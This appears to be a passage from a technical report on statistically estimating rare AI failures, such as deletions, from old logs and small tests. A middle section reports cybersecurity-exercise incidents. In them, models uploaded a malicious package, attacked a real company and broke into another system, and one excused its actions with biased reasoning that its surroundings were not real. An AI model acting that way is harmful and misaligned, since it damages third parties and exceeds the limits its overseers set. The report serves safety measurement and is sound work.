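Shares can change even if the failure rate on each kind of task stays the same. Suppose users ask an agent either to edit documents or to free up storage. The table gives failures per 100,000 runs.

| | All failures | Deletions | Portion of runs last year | Portion of runs this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing documents | 200 | 1 | 98% | 90% |
| Freeing up storage | 200 | 51 | 2% | 10% |

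Last year's deletion rate was 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 51 = 2 in 100,000, or 1% of all failures. This year's is 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 51 = 6 in 100,000, or 3%. The total failure rate is 200 in 100,000 in both years, so a developer who watches only the total would not see that deletions have tripled.

A developer who knows the new mix of tasks could calculate a separate share for each kind of task and combine them in the new proportions. But the old logs contained only five deletions. About half of them would have come from each kind of task, so each share would be based on two or three cases.

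Williams and colleagues found signs that how people use a model affects how often it misbehaves. The median variation in weekly misbehaviour rates while a model was in service was larger than the median change between successive models, although the biggest changes were between models. OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions during these periods, so changes in use don't account for all of the weekly variation. In another comparison, forecasts based on recent conversations were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, compared with 2.44 for forecasts based on public conversations from 2023 and 2024.

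### Failures with no earlier history

A new failure mode has no past share. "Calculator hacking" first appeared with GPT-5.1, so its share estimated from GPT-5's logs would have been zero. By GPT-5.4 it was as common as failures in the hate category. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff trying out a model built for very long tasks in July 2026 saw failures that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures.

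Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents are a class of failure with almost no earlier cases. The company gave its models hacking exercises and told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, tried repeatedly to abandon the task, and then broke into someone else's system. In the remaining incident, an internal research model stopped its attack once it identified the target as real.

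Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe as these four. That is a rate of 0.8 incidents per 100 million transcripts, but most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts from exercises in which a model might have reached the internet found three of the four. That rate is about 2 in 100,000, roughly 2,500 times as high. The incidents also weren't independent, because they all happened in exercises built by the same outside partner.

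Predicting from milder behaviour would have underestimated how often Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in the simulated exercises. Anthropic considers the incidents severe forms of failures it already knew about, including biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Late in training, Anthropic's classifier found mild cases of biased reasoning in 2.6% of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 2.0% for Mythos 5. In the simulated exercises, Opus 4.6 took severely harmful actions in 21% of runs. At the same ratio of severe to mild, Mythos 5 would have done so in 16%, but it did so in 82%. The comparison is rough because the two models had different training tasks. The excuse Mythos 5 used in its incident, that its surroundings weren't real, made up only 0.5% of the mild cases found in its training.

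### Redrawn categories

Shares also change when people redefine what they are counting. Anthropic first described three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and considered them closer to operational failures than to misalignment. In September, after a longer investigation, the company concluded that the models' behaviour had been misaligned. A database that followed Anthropic's descriptions would have moved the same three incidents from one class to another.

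Tests also change. OpenAI warns in Astra's system card that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and datasets change. It has retired two of its older prompt-injection tests because recent models almost always pass them. It also replaced some of Astra's alignment tests less than three weeks after releasing the model.

The best remedy is to regrade the old outputs under the new definitions, as OpenAI did for GPT-5 when it changed its graders. But a developer can do this only if it still has the old outputs, and outsiders who have only the published percentages can't do it.

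### Would a developer notice?

Suppose the share of deletions has tripled from 1% to 3%, as in the storage example. A test of 20,000 runs produces about 40 failures, so the expected number of deletions rises from 0.4 to 1.2. If the developer investigates only when there are three or more deletions, the chance of noticing is 12%. Investigating when there are two or more would raise it to 34%. But an unchanged share of 1% also produces two or more deletions 6% of the time, so a developer who applied this rule to 100 such failure modes would have about six false alarms per test.

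With 400 failures, the developer could investigate if nine or more were deletions. That would happen only 2% of the time if the share were unchanged and about 85% of the time if it had tripled. But collecting 400 failures takes about 200,000 runs. At the tripled share, the developer would expect 12 deletions in those runs. That is enough to estimate the deletion rate directly with a relative error of 29%, so the developer would hardly need the old share by the time the test could reliably detect the change.

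This calculation is also too optimistic, because it treats the old 1% as exact. If the old logs had 5 deletions among 500 failures and the new test has 9 among 400, chance alone would produce a rise at least that large about 11% of the time. Rarer failures require an even larger test. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% just as reliably would take about 4,000 failures, or two million runs.

A fall in the share is even harder to see, because a count of zero is the most likely result both before and after it. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) gives an example from experiments on how models respond when their tools occasionally fail. The three lowest failure rates were at most one in 1,000, and each set had only 50 trials, too few to make a failure likely. None of the 90 sets run at those rates contained a tool failure, so a graph of the results would seem to show the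 effect disappearing.

New failure modes can go unnoticed too. Before they looked at how GPT-5.4 had behaved in use, Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new kind of misalignment would have to be for them to find it. They assumed that their audit would catch anything that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. This gave a threshold of 2.9 in 100,000. They found nothing new, but a failure as rare as the deletions in the running example (2 in 100,000) would have been below the threshold.

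### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to use only recent data, but this leaves fewer cases. Suppose the 500 old failures came from ten earlier models, 50 from each. Keeping only the latest two models leaves 100 failures, of which we would expect one to be a deletion. The relative error of the share rises from 44% to about 100%, and there is a 37% chance that the remaining logs contain no deletions.

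A gentler version gives older data gradually less weight. Chen, Yang and Hsia (2008), in *Weighted least-square estimation of demand product mix*, developed this for computer chips, where new generations keep replacing old ones. Each step back in time multiplies the weight by 1 − α, where α is between 0 and 1. A large α follows changes quickly but is sensitive to noise. To choose α, they looked at how closely each period's demand resembled the previous period's. Close resemblance suggests a trend, so recent data should count for more. This measure responded too slowly when calculated over 50 periods and was too noisy over 15. A developer with a few past models, and zero or one deletion from each, has far too little data to choose α this way.

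Another approach is to model how the shares change. In *Dirichlet Proportions Model for Hierarchically Coherent Probabilistic Forecasting*, Das, Kong and colleagues (2023) trained one neural network on all the families in a dataset. From a family's past totals and shares, it predicts a range of possible totals and a Dirichlet distribution of possible shares for each future period. Multiplying random draws from the two gives forecasts for the members that always add up to the total. The network beat the best existing methods on most of the six datasets, by up to 26%.

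The method works because the network can learn how shares usually move by training on many families with long histories, which AI developers don't have. Zeros are also a problem, because the training formula uses the logarithm of each share, which is undefined at zero. Das and colleagues therefore add a small constant to every share. For failures that are nearly always absent, that constant could matter more than the data.

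Coarser classes are easier to estimate. Suppose the developer groups deletions with other destructive actions, and the old logs contain 50 destructive actions, 5 of them deletions. The relative error of the class's share is then 13%. This share is steadier partly because it responds less to changes in deletions, which the developer is worried about. If deletions triple and the other destructive actions stay the same, the share rises only from 10% to 12%.

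The remaining option is to keep the old share and admit that it may have changed, by using a wider prior in the Poisson-gamma model. Suppose that shares typically rise or fall by a factor of two between models, roughly what happened in OpenAI's nine categories. If the change follows a lognormal distribution, its relative variance is

e^((ln 2)²) − 1 = 0.62

The relative variance of a gamma prior is 1/a, so even unlimited logs from the previous model can't justify an a above 1/0.62, or 1.6, which is equivalent to 1.6 past deletions. Because the logs contain only five deletions, a falls further, to about 1.1, with b at about 53,000 runs. After a clean test of 20,000 runs, the estimated deletion rate is then 1.5 in 100,000, with an upper bound of 4.3. When the developer gave the old logs full weight, with a = 5, the estimate was 1.9 and the upper bound 3.4. The wider prior's bound better reflects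 the uncertainty, but a tripled share would raise the deletion rate to 6 in 100,000, which is still above that bound.

### Testing the method on failures of known rate

Developers can't check an estimate for a failure they have hardly ever seen. They can, however, make a common failure artificially rare and see which method recovers its true rate. A backtest of this kind would have six steps:

1. Choose a failure that is common enough to have a well-measured rate for several successive models.
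2. Thin the data by keeping each case with a small probability q and treating the rest as harmless runs. Use the same q for the old logs and the new test, and make it small enough that the test usually contains zero to two cases. The true rate is now q times the original.
3. Estimate this rate by a direct count, by a fixed share of the new total and by partial pooling.
4. Calculate the log score of each method on runs that none of them used, and check whether its upper bound is above the true rate.
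5. Repeat with many random thinnings and many failure modes. Keep the draws with more than two cases, because discarding them would make the direct count look too low.
6. Move forward one model at a time, using only data that would have been available before each release to choose the shares, priors and classes.

As a small example, the published rate for hate was 17.8 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 39.0 for GPT-5.4. Keeping one case in twenty reduces these rates to 0.89 and 1.95. The example assumes that the test covers 20,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and that the forecaster knows the old share and the new total exactly. The partial pooling estimate uses the fixed-share forecast as its prior mean and a = 1.6, which allows for a typical twofold change.

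| Method | Estimate after no cases | Upper bound after no cases | Average log-score penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct count, plus half a failure | 2.5 | 15 | 1.26 |
| Fixed share | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.34 |
| Partial pooling | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.33 |

The estimates and bounds are per 100,000 replies. The penalty is for a Poisson forecast of the next 100,000 replies, averaged over the number of cases the test might find. The two methods that use the old share have nearly the same penalty, far below that of the direct count. But the fixed-share method doesn't allow for a change in the share, so its upper bound is about half the true rate of 1.95. The other two upper bounds are above the true rate, and the one from partial pooling is much closer to it.

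This example covers one failure mode over one release. Averaging over a thousand random thinnings of the same data would remove the chance variation between them, but they would all contain the same change in the share. To learn how often shares change, and by how much, a developer needs many failure modes and many releases. Four models provide only three releases to forecast, and a change in training can affect many modes at once, so their shares may not change independently.

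The method may pass such a backtest and still do poorly on failures that are rare to begin with. A thinned failure still rises and falls like the common failure it came from, but naturally rare failures may be harder to forecast, since the smallest categories in the OpenAI data and in Lia and Dipta's tests had the largest forecasting errors. Developers can check for this by sorting the backtest results by each failure's rate before thinning. If the errors grow as the failures become less common, the method will probably do even worse on failures rarer than those tested.

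Random thinning also leaves the data cleaner than real data on rare failures. It removes false alarms and real failures in equal proportion, so if 90% of the flags for the common failure were correct, about 90% of the remaining flags will be too. When a failure is naturally rare, most flags may be false. Thinning also leaves the remaining cases spread across many tasks, while cases of a naturally rare failure may all come from one faulty tool or, like Anthropic's incidents, from one set of exercises. Removing whole tasks at random, instead of single cases, would reproduce some of this clustering.

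Finally, rare failures may need a combination of causes that common ones don't. When all four of Lia and Dipta's hazards were present, up to 18.9% of the failures had not occurred in any of the matching runs with a single hazard. Thinning a set of single-cause failures won't produce any that need two causes.

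## When is it better to measure a rare failure directly?

Counting failures directly is better once the developer can do enough runs to expect a few of them. The table shows how many runs that takes.

| Precision wanted | Expected failures | Rate of 1 in 1,000 | Rate of 1 in 10,000 | Rate of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of three, 95% of the time | 5 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
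| Relative error of 20% | 25 | 25,000 | 250,000 | 2.5 million |
| Relative error of 10% | 100 | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |

Old logs carry only as much weight as 53,000 new runs under the prior that allows for a typical twofold change in the share. A slightly larger direct test should therefore count for more than the logs, even though it would find only about one deletion, too few for a precise estimate.

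Someone also has to decide whether each run failed. At 30 seconds a run, a person would need about 4,200 hours to label 500,000 runs. An automated grader with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 500 false alarms, which a person could check in about four hours, but the developer would still have to find out how many failures the grader misses. For agents, the runs may cost more than the labels. At $100 per task, 500,000 runs would cost $50 million.

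Running some prompts more often than others can reduce the number of runs needed. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) starts with a few runs of every prompt, then assigns the extra runs to find failures that the first round missed, but a raw count from prompts chosen this way would exaggerate the failure rate.

### Sampling where failures are common

Importance sampling corrects for such a choice. The tester deliberately runs the tasks on which failures are likely, then gives each failure a weight that reflects how common its task is in ordinary use:

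estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x)

Here, P(x) is the probability of task x in ordinary use and Q(x) is its probability in the test. The value of f(x) is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose an agent deletes data only on the 1% of tasks that involve cleaning up old files, and its overall deletion rate is 2 in 100,000. Its rate on those tasks is 200 in 100,000, so 20,000 runs on them should produce 40 deletions. Weighting each deletion by 0.01, the tasks' share of the total, gives 0.4/20,000, or 2 in 100,000. The relative error is 16%, compared with 158% for 20,000 ordinary runs.

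The saving is much smaller if failures are spread across tasks. In the storage example, with last year's mix of tasks, about half of the deletions came from document editing, which made up 98% of runs. Even the best division of runs between the two kinds of task would reduce the total needed by a factor of only 1.6.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used importance sampling on school maths problems. They varied the names and numbers in each problem to produce about 100,000 versions. One model's errors on a juggling problem were highly concentrated, with 82% of them in versions where the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. The method finds such patterns automatically:

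1. Draw versions at random and see which ones the model gets wrong.
2. Make the names and numbers in those versions more likely, and draw again.
3. After ten rounds, mix in some draws from the original distribution so that no version is excluded.
4. Weight each failure by P(x)/Q(x).

In most tests, this method needed less than half as many runs as random sampling for the same precision. The largest reduction was 156-fold, with the best settings chosen afterwards, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a problem where a failure meant that the majority of 16 answers was wrong. With a majority of four answers, there was almost no reduction on the same problem. Voting removes random mistakes and leaves systematic ones, which are easier to target.

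The method also needs examples of failures before it can learn where they occur. On one problem, Kim and colleagues used it to measure failure rates of 25 to 61 in 100,000 for three models. For problems on which a model never failed, they could give only an upper bound of 0.5 in 100,000.

### Sampling more failures from a single prompt

The same correction works for different answers to one prompt. The tester draws answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then weights each failure by the answer's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

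With this approach, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tested its method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, which it could check most reliably, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct counting. However, about one estimate in twenty was still wrong by a factor of 16 or more.

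Large errors occur when the altered model produces only some forms of the failure. Suppose a failure has two forms, each with a rate of 1 in 100,000. The altered model produces form A in 10% of runs, but form B in only 1 in 10 million. A batch of 1,000 runs will contain about 100 cases of A and almost certainly none of B. The estimate will be about 1 in 100,000, half the true rate, and the 100 failures will make it look precise. About once in 10,000 batches, a case of B will appear with a weight of 100 and push the estimate to 10%. These rare high estimates make the average correct, but almost every batch gives an estimate that is too low.

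Long outputs make the weights less stable. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the weight is the product of the ratios for all the tokens. If the two versions differ by 1% on every token, always in the same direction, the weight is 1.6 after 48 tokens and about 21,000 after 1,000. This is a serious problem for agents, whose runs can be far longer than the outputs in these tests.

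Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid the altered model in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They generate many answers in parallel and pause at intervals to copy the unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure and drop some of the others. They divide each copied answer's weight among its copies, so the estimate remains correct on average.

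In a test on a small story-writing model that produced toxic text about 1.2 times in 100,000, the best version of this method was about twice as efficient as direct counting. Over 40 repetitions, its estimates averaged 1.3 in 100,000, but their standard deviation was 2.0, so a single estimate would have been little use. Two other versions, which chose the answers to copy differently, were less efficient than direct counting.

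### Extrapolating from settings in which the failure is common

Suppose a tester can adjust a setting that makes the failure more common. The failure rate is 10% at setting 4 and 1% at setting 3. If each further step down also divides the rate by ten, the rate at setting 0, the model as released, is 1 in 100,000. A few hundred runs at each of settings 3 and 4 are enough to make this estimate. But if each step below setting 3 divides the rate by only eight, the true rate is about 2 in 100,000, twice the estimate.

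ALE, the method that Reichherzer and colleagues developed, extrapolates in this way but needs labelled runs at only one setting. An unlabelled scan first identifies a setting at which failures are frequent but the line has not yet started to bend. The estimate is then

estimated rate = (m/n) × e^(−sd)

where m of the n labelled runs failed, d is the distance from that setting down to the model of interest, and s is the slope of the line. The slope comes from the failures themselves. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs. The slope of its logarithm therefore equals the average slope of the log-probabilities of the failures, which the tester can calculate from token probabilities. In one example, 1,024 runs included 124 failures, enough to estimate both the rate and the slope.

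Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 targets, each a combination of a coding failure and a version of the model. ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of them, including some with rates of a few in 100,000. Each estimate used about 1,000 labelled runs and typically a few thousand unlabelled ones. In a related set of 49 targets, a direct count using the same number of labelled runs would have found no failures for 30 of the targets.

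These results cover only failures common enough to measure by direct counting, because each of the 41 targets had at least five failures in its direct count. The tests also used one small model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code.

ALE did worse on longer code, where a failure could take several forms. Its largest underestimate was about 1 in 100,000, for a failure with a direct count of 8 in 100,000. All eight failures were programs that read the file safely but didn't handle a particular error, a form that was rare among the failures ALE had sampled. Importance sampling was more accurate when the sample covered nearly all forms of the failure. When it didn't, the estimate was sometimes too low by a factor of more than 20, and once by a factor of 77. A tester can't know which situation applies without the direct count that these methods are meant to replace.

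### When the prompts vary

A model's failure rate on one prompt may be a poor estimate of its rate on similar prompts. Angell and colleagues used an AI model to reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways that weren't meant to trick the models under test. In one case, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from less than 1 in a million to 19% with the most effective rewording.

Other researchers have studied rarity across inputs instead. Wu and Hilton, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), estimated how often random inputs would make a model choose a particular next token when it always picks the most likely one. Parulekar and Liu, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), continued this work with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They report that importance sampling often fails to find any input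 that produces the rarest tokens, so it estimates zero. Their own method often did best when underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could do best when underestimates counted much more.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how bad the worst prompt will be when a model receives many more prompts than the test contained. They used extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. If p is a prompt's probability of failure, its score is

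ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Among the riskiest prompts, the score tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest scores in a test and extended it.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability p of at least 0.034%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1.8%. The corresponding values of −ln p are about 8 and 4. If this value halves again with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, one prompt in 10,000 will have a failure probability of at least 14%, and one in 100,000 at least 37%. A prompt that occurs once in 100,000 runs and fails 37% of the time adds only 0.37 failures per 100,000 runs to the overall rate. The forecast is therefore more useful for predicting whether some prompt will fail reliably than for estimating the average rate.

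In tests of harmful requests, 86% of the forecasts made from 900 test prompts for the worst of 90,000 prompts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all test sizes, the figure was 72%. The forecasts depend heavily on which ten prompts happen to score highest. They also assume that real prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which may not be true if attackers adapt to the model.

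### How do these methods compare with splitting a total?

| | Splitting a total | Direct count | Importance sampling | ALE | Extreme-value forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Failure counts for old and new models | The model's outputs | Outputs if the tasks vary, usually token probabilities for a single prompt | Two checkpoints (saved versions of a model) and their token probabilities | Failure probability of each test prompt |
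| Must testers define the failure beforehand? | Yes, in both datasets | No, if they keep the outputs | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Cost | Little beyond the ordinary test | About 500,000 runs at 1 in 100,000, for a factor of three | From no saving to hundreds of times less than a direct count | About 1,000 labelled runs per prompt, plus the scan | Hundreds of prompts, often with many runs each |
| What it covers | Deployment, if the total does | Whatever the runs represent | A set of tasks or one prompt | One prompt, in the tests so far | The riskiest of many prompts |
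| If its main assumption fails | Wrong by the same factor as the share | Biased if the runs don't resemble real use | Usually too low | Too high or too low | Can be wrong by more than a factor of ten |

Several methods require access that developers have to their own models but outsiders usually lack. A company's customers can run its model and count failures, but they usually can't obtain two checkpoints with complete token probabilities.

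Methods that need a failure defined in advance can give poor estimates if the definition later changes. Liu and colleagues tested this by widening the definition of toxic text after they had collected their samples. Two methods that had concentrated on the original definition gave estimates about 60% too low for the widest one. Their own method, which samples from the unaltered model, was within 15%. Only a broad test can help with failures that nobody has defined, for example by providing a Good-Turing estimate of their combined rate.

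When a deployment has many different prompts, ALE can need more runs than a direct count. Suppose a developer uses ALE on 200 representative prompts and averages the results. If each prompt takes the average number of runs and labels from the tests on short code, the total is about 720,000 runs, 205,000 of them labelled. A direct count spread over the same mix of prompts needs about 500,000 runs to measure a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within a factor of three. ALE would still need fewer labels. Mathematically, ALE could also use a single batch of runs spread over many prompts, but Reichherzer and colleagues did not test this.

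Direct counts also have better guarantees. According to *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), earlier methods for estimating rare behaviour in language models have no theoretical guarantee of accuracy, so they are not enough to certify that a model is safe. Direct counting gives a valid upper bound on the failure rate, even when no failures are found, if the runs are independent, resemble real use and are labelled accurately.

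### Correcting a share with a few direct measurements

A developer can check whether the old shares still hold by using failures that are common enough to count. Suppose the old shares predict a rate of 20 in 100,000 for each of five failure modes, so that a test of 50,000 runs should find about ten cases of each. Counts of 8, 12, 10, 7 and 13 would be consistent with the old shares. Counts of 3, 24, 9, 5 and 19 would vary far more than chance could explain, and would suggest that the shares had typically changed by a factor of about two. The developer could then use a prior for deletions that is wide enough to allow for changes of that size. This check uses the new model, unlike a thinning backtest on earlier releases, but it still assumes that the deletion share is about as stable as the others.

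Direct runs can also go to the tasks that contribute most to the rate. In this year's mix of tasks from the storage example, 10% of runs free up storage, with a deletion rate of 51 in 100,000. If the developer spends all 20,000 test runs on these tasks, the test should find about ten deletions, compared with 1.2 for the ordinary mix. The old logs can still supply the rate for document editing, 1 in 100,000, which gives a combined rate of

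0.10 × 51 + 0.90 × 1 = 6 in 100,000

Even if the true rate for document editing is twice the old one, the combined estimate is only 0.9 in 100,000 too low.

If the direct measurement is also uncertain, the developer can average the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one. Suppose the pooled estimate, which uses the old share, puts the deletion rate at 2 in 100,000, and ALE puts it at 6. The variance of the pooled estimate's logarithm is about 0.68, which allows for having only five old cases and for a typical twofold change in the share. If ALE is typically wrong by a factor of two, the variance of its logarithm is 0.48. Weighting each logarithm by the inverse of its variance gives an estimate of 3.8 in 100,000, with a typical error of a factor of 1.7. Errors of this size would make the two estimates differ by a factor of three or more about 30% of the time, so the disagreement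 is no reason to reject either. But the average makes sense only if both estimates refer to the same mix of prompts.

Uesato and colleagues proposed the simpler rule of running both importance sampling and a direct count, and using the direct count if it finds at least several failures. This protects against cases where importance sampling does badly, and it takes at most twice as many attempts as direct counting alone. In their humanoid test, importance sampling took 15,000 attempts to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, while direct counting took 510,000.

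With a pooled estimate, the same rule requires no extra testing, because the ordinary test already provides the direct count, but it can change the estimate abruptly. If the developer accepts a direct count of three, three deletions in 20,000 runs would raise the estimated rate from 2 to 15 in 100,000. Partial pooling, with the prior that allows for a twofold change in the share, would raise it to 5.6 in 100,000. In either case the developer should do more runs, since a true rate of 2 in 100,000 would produce three or more deletions less than 1% of the time.
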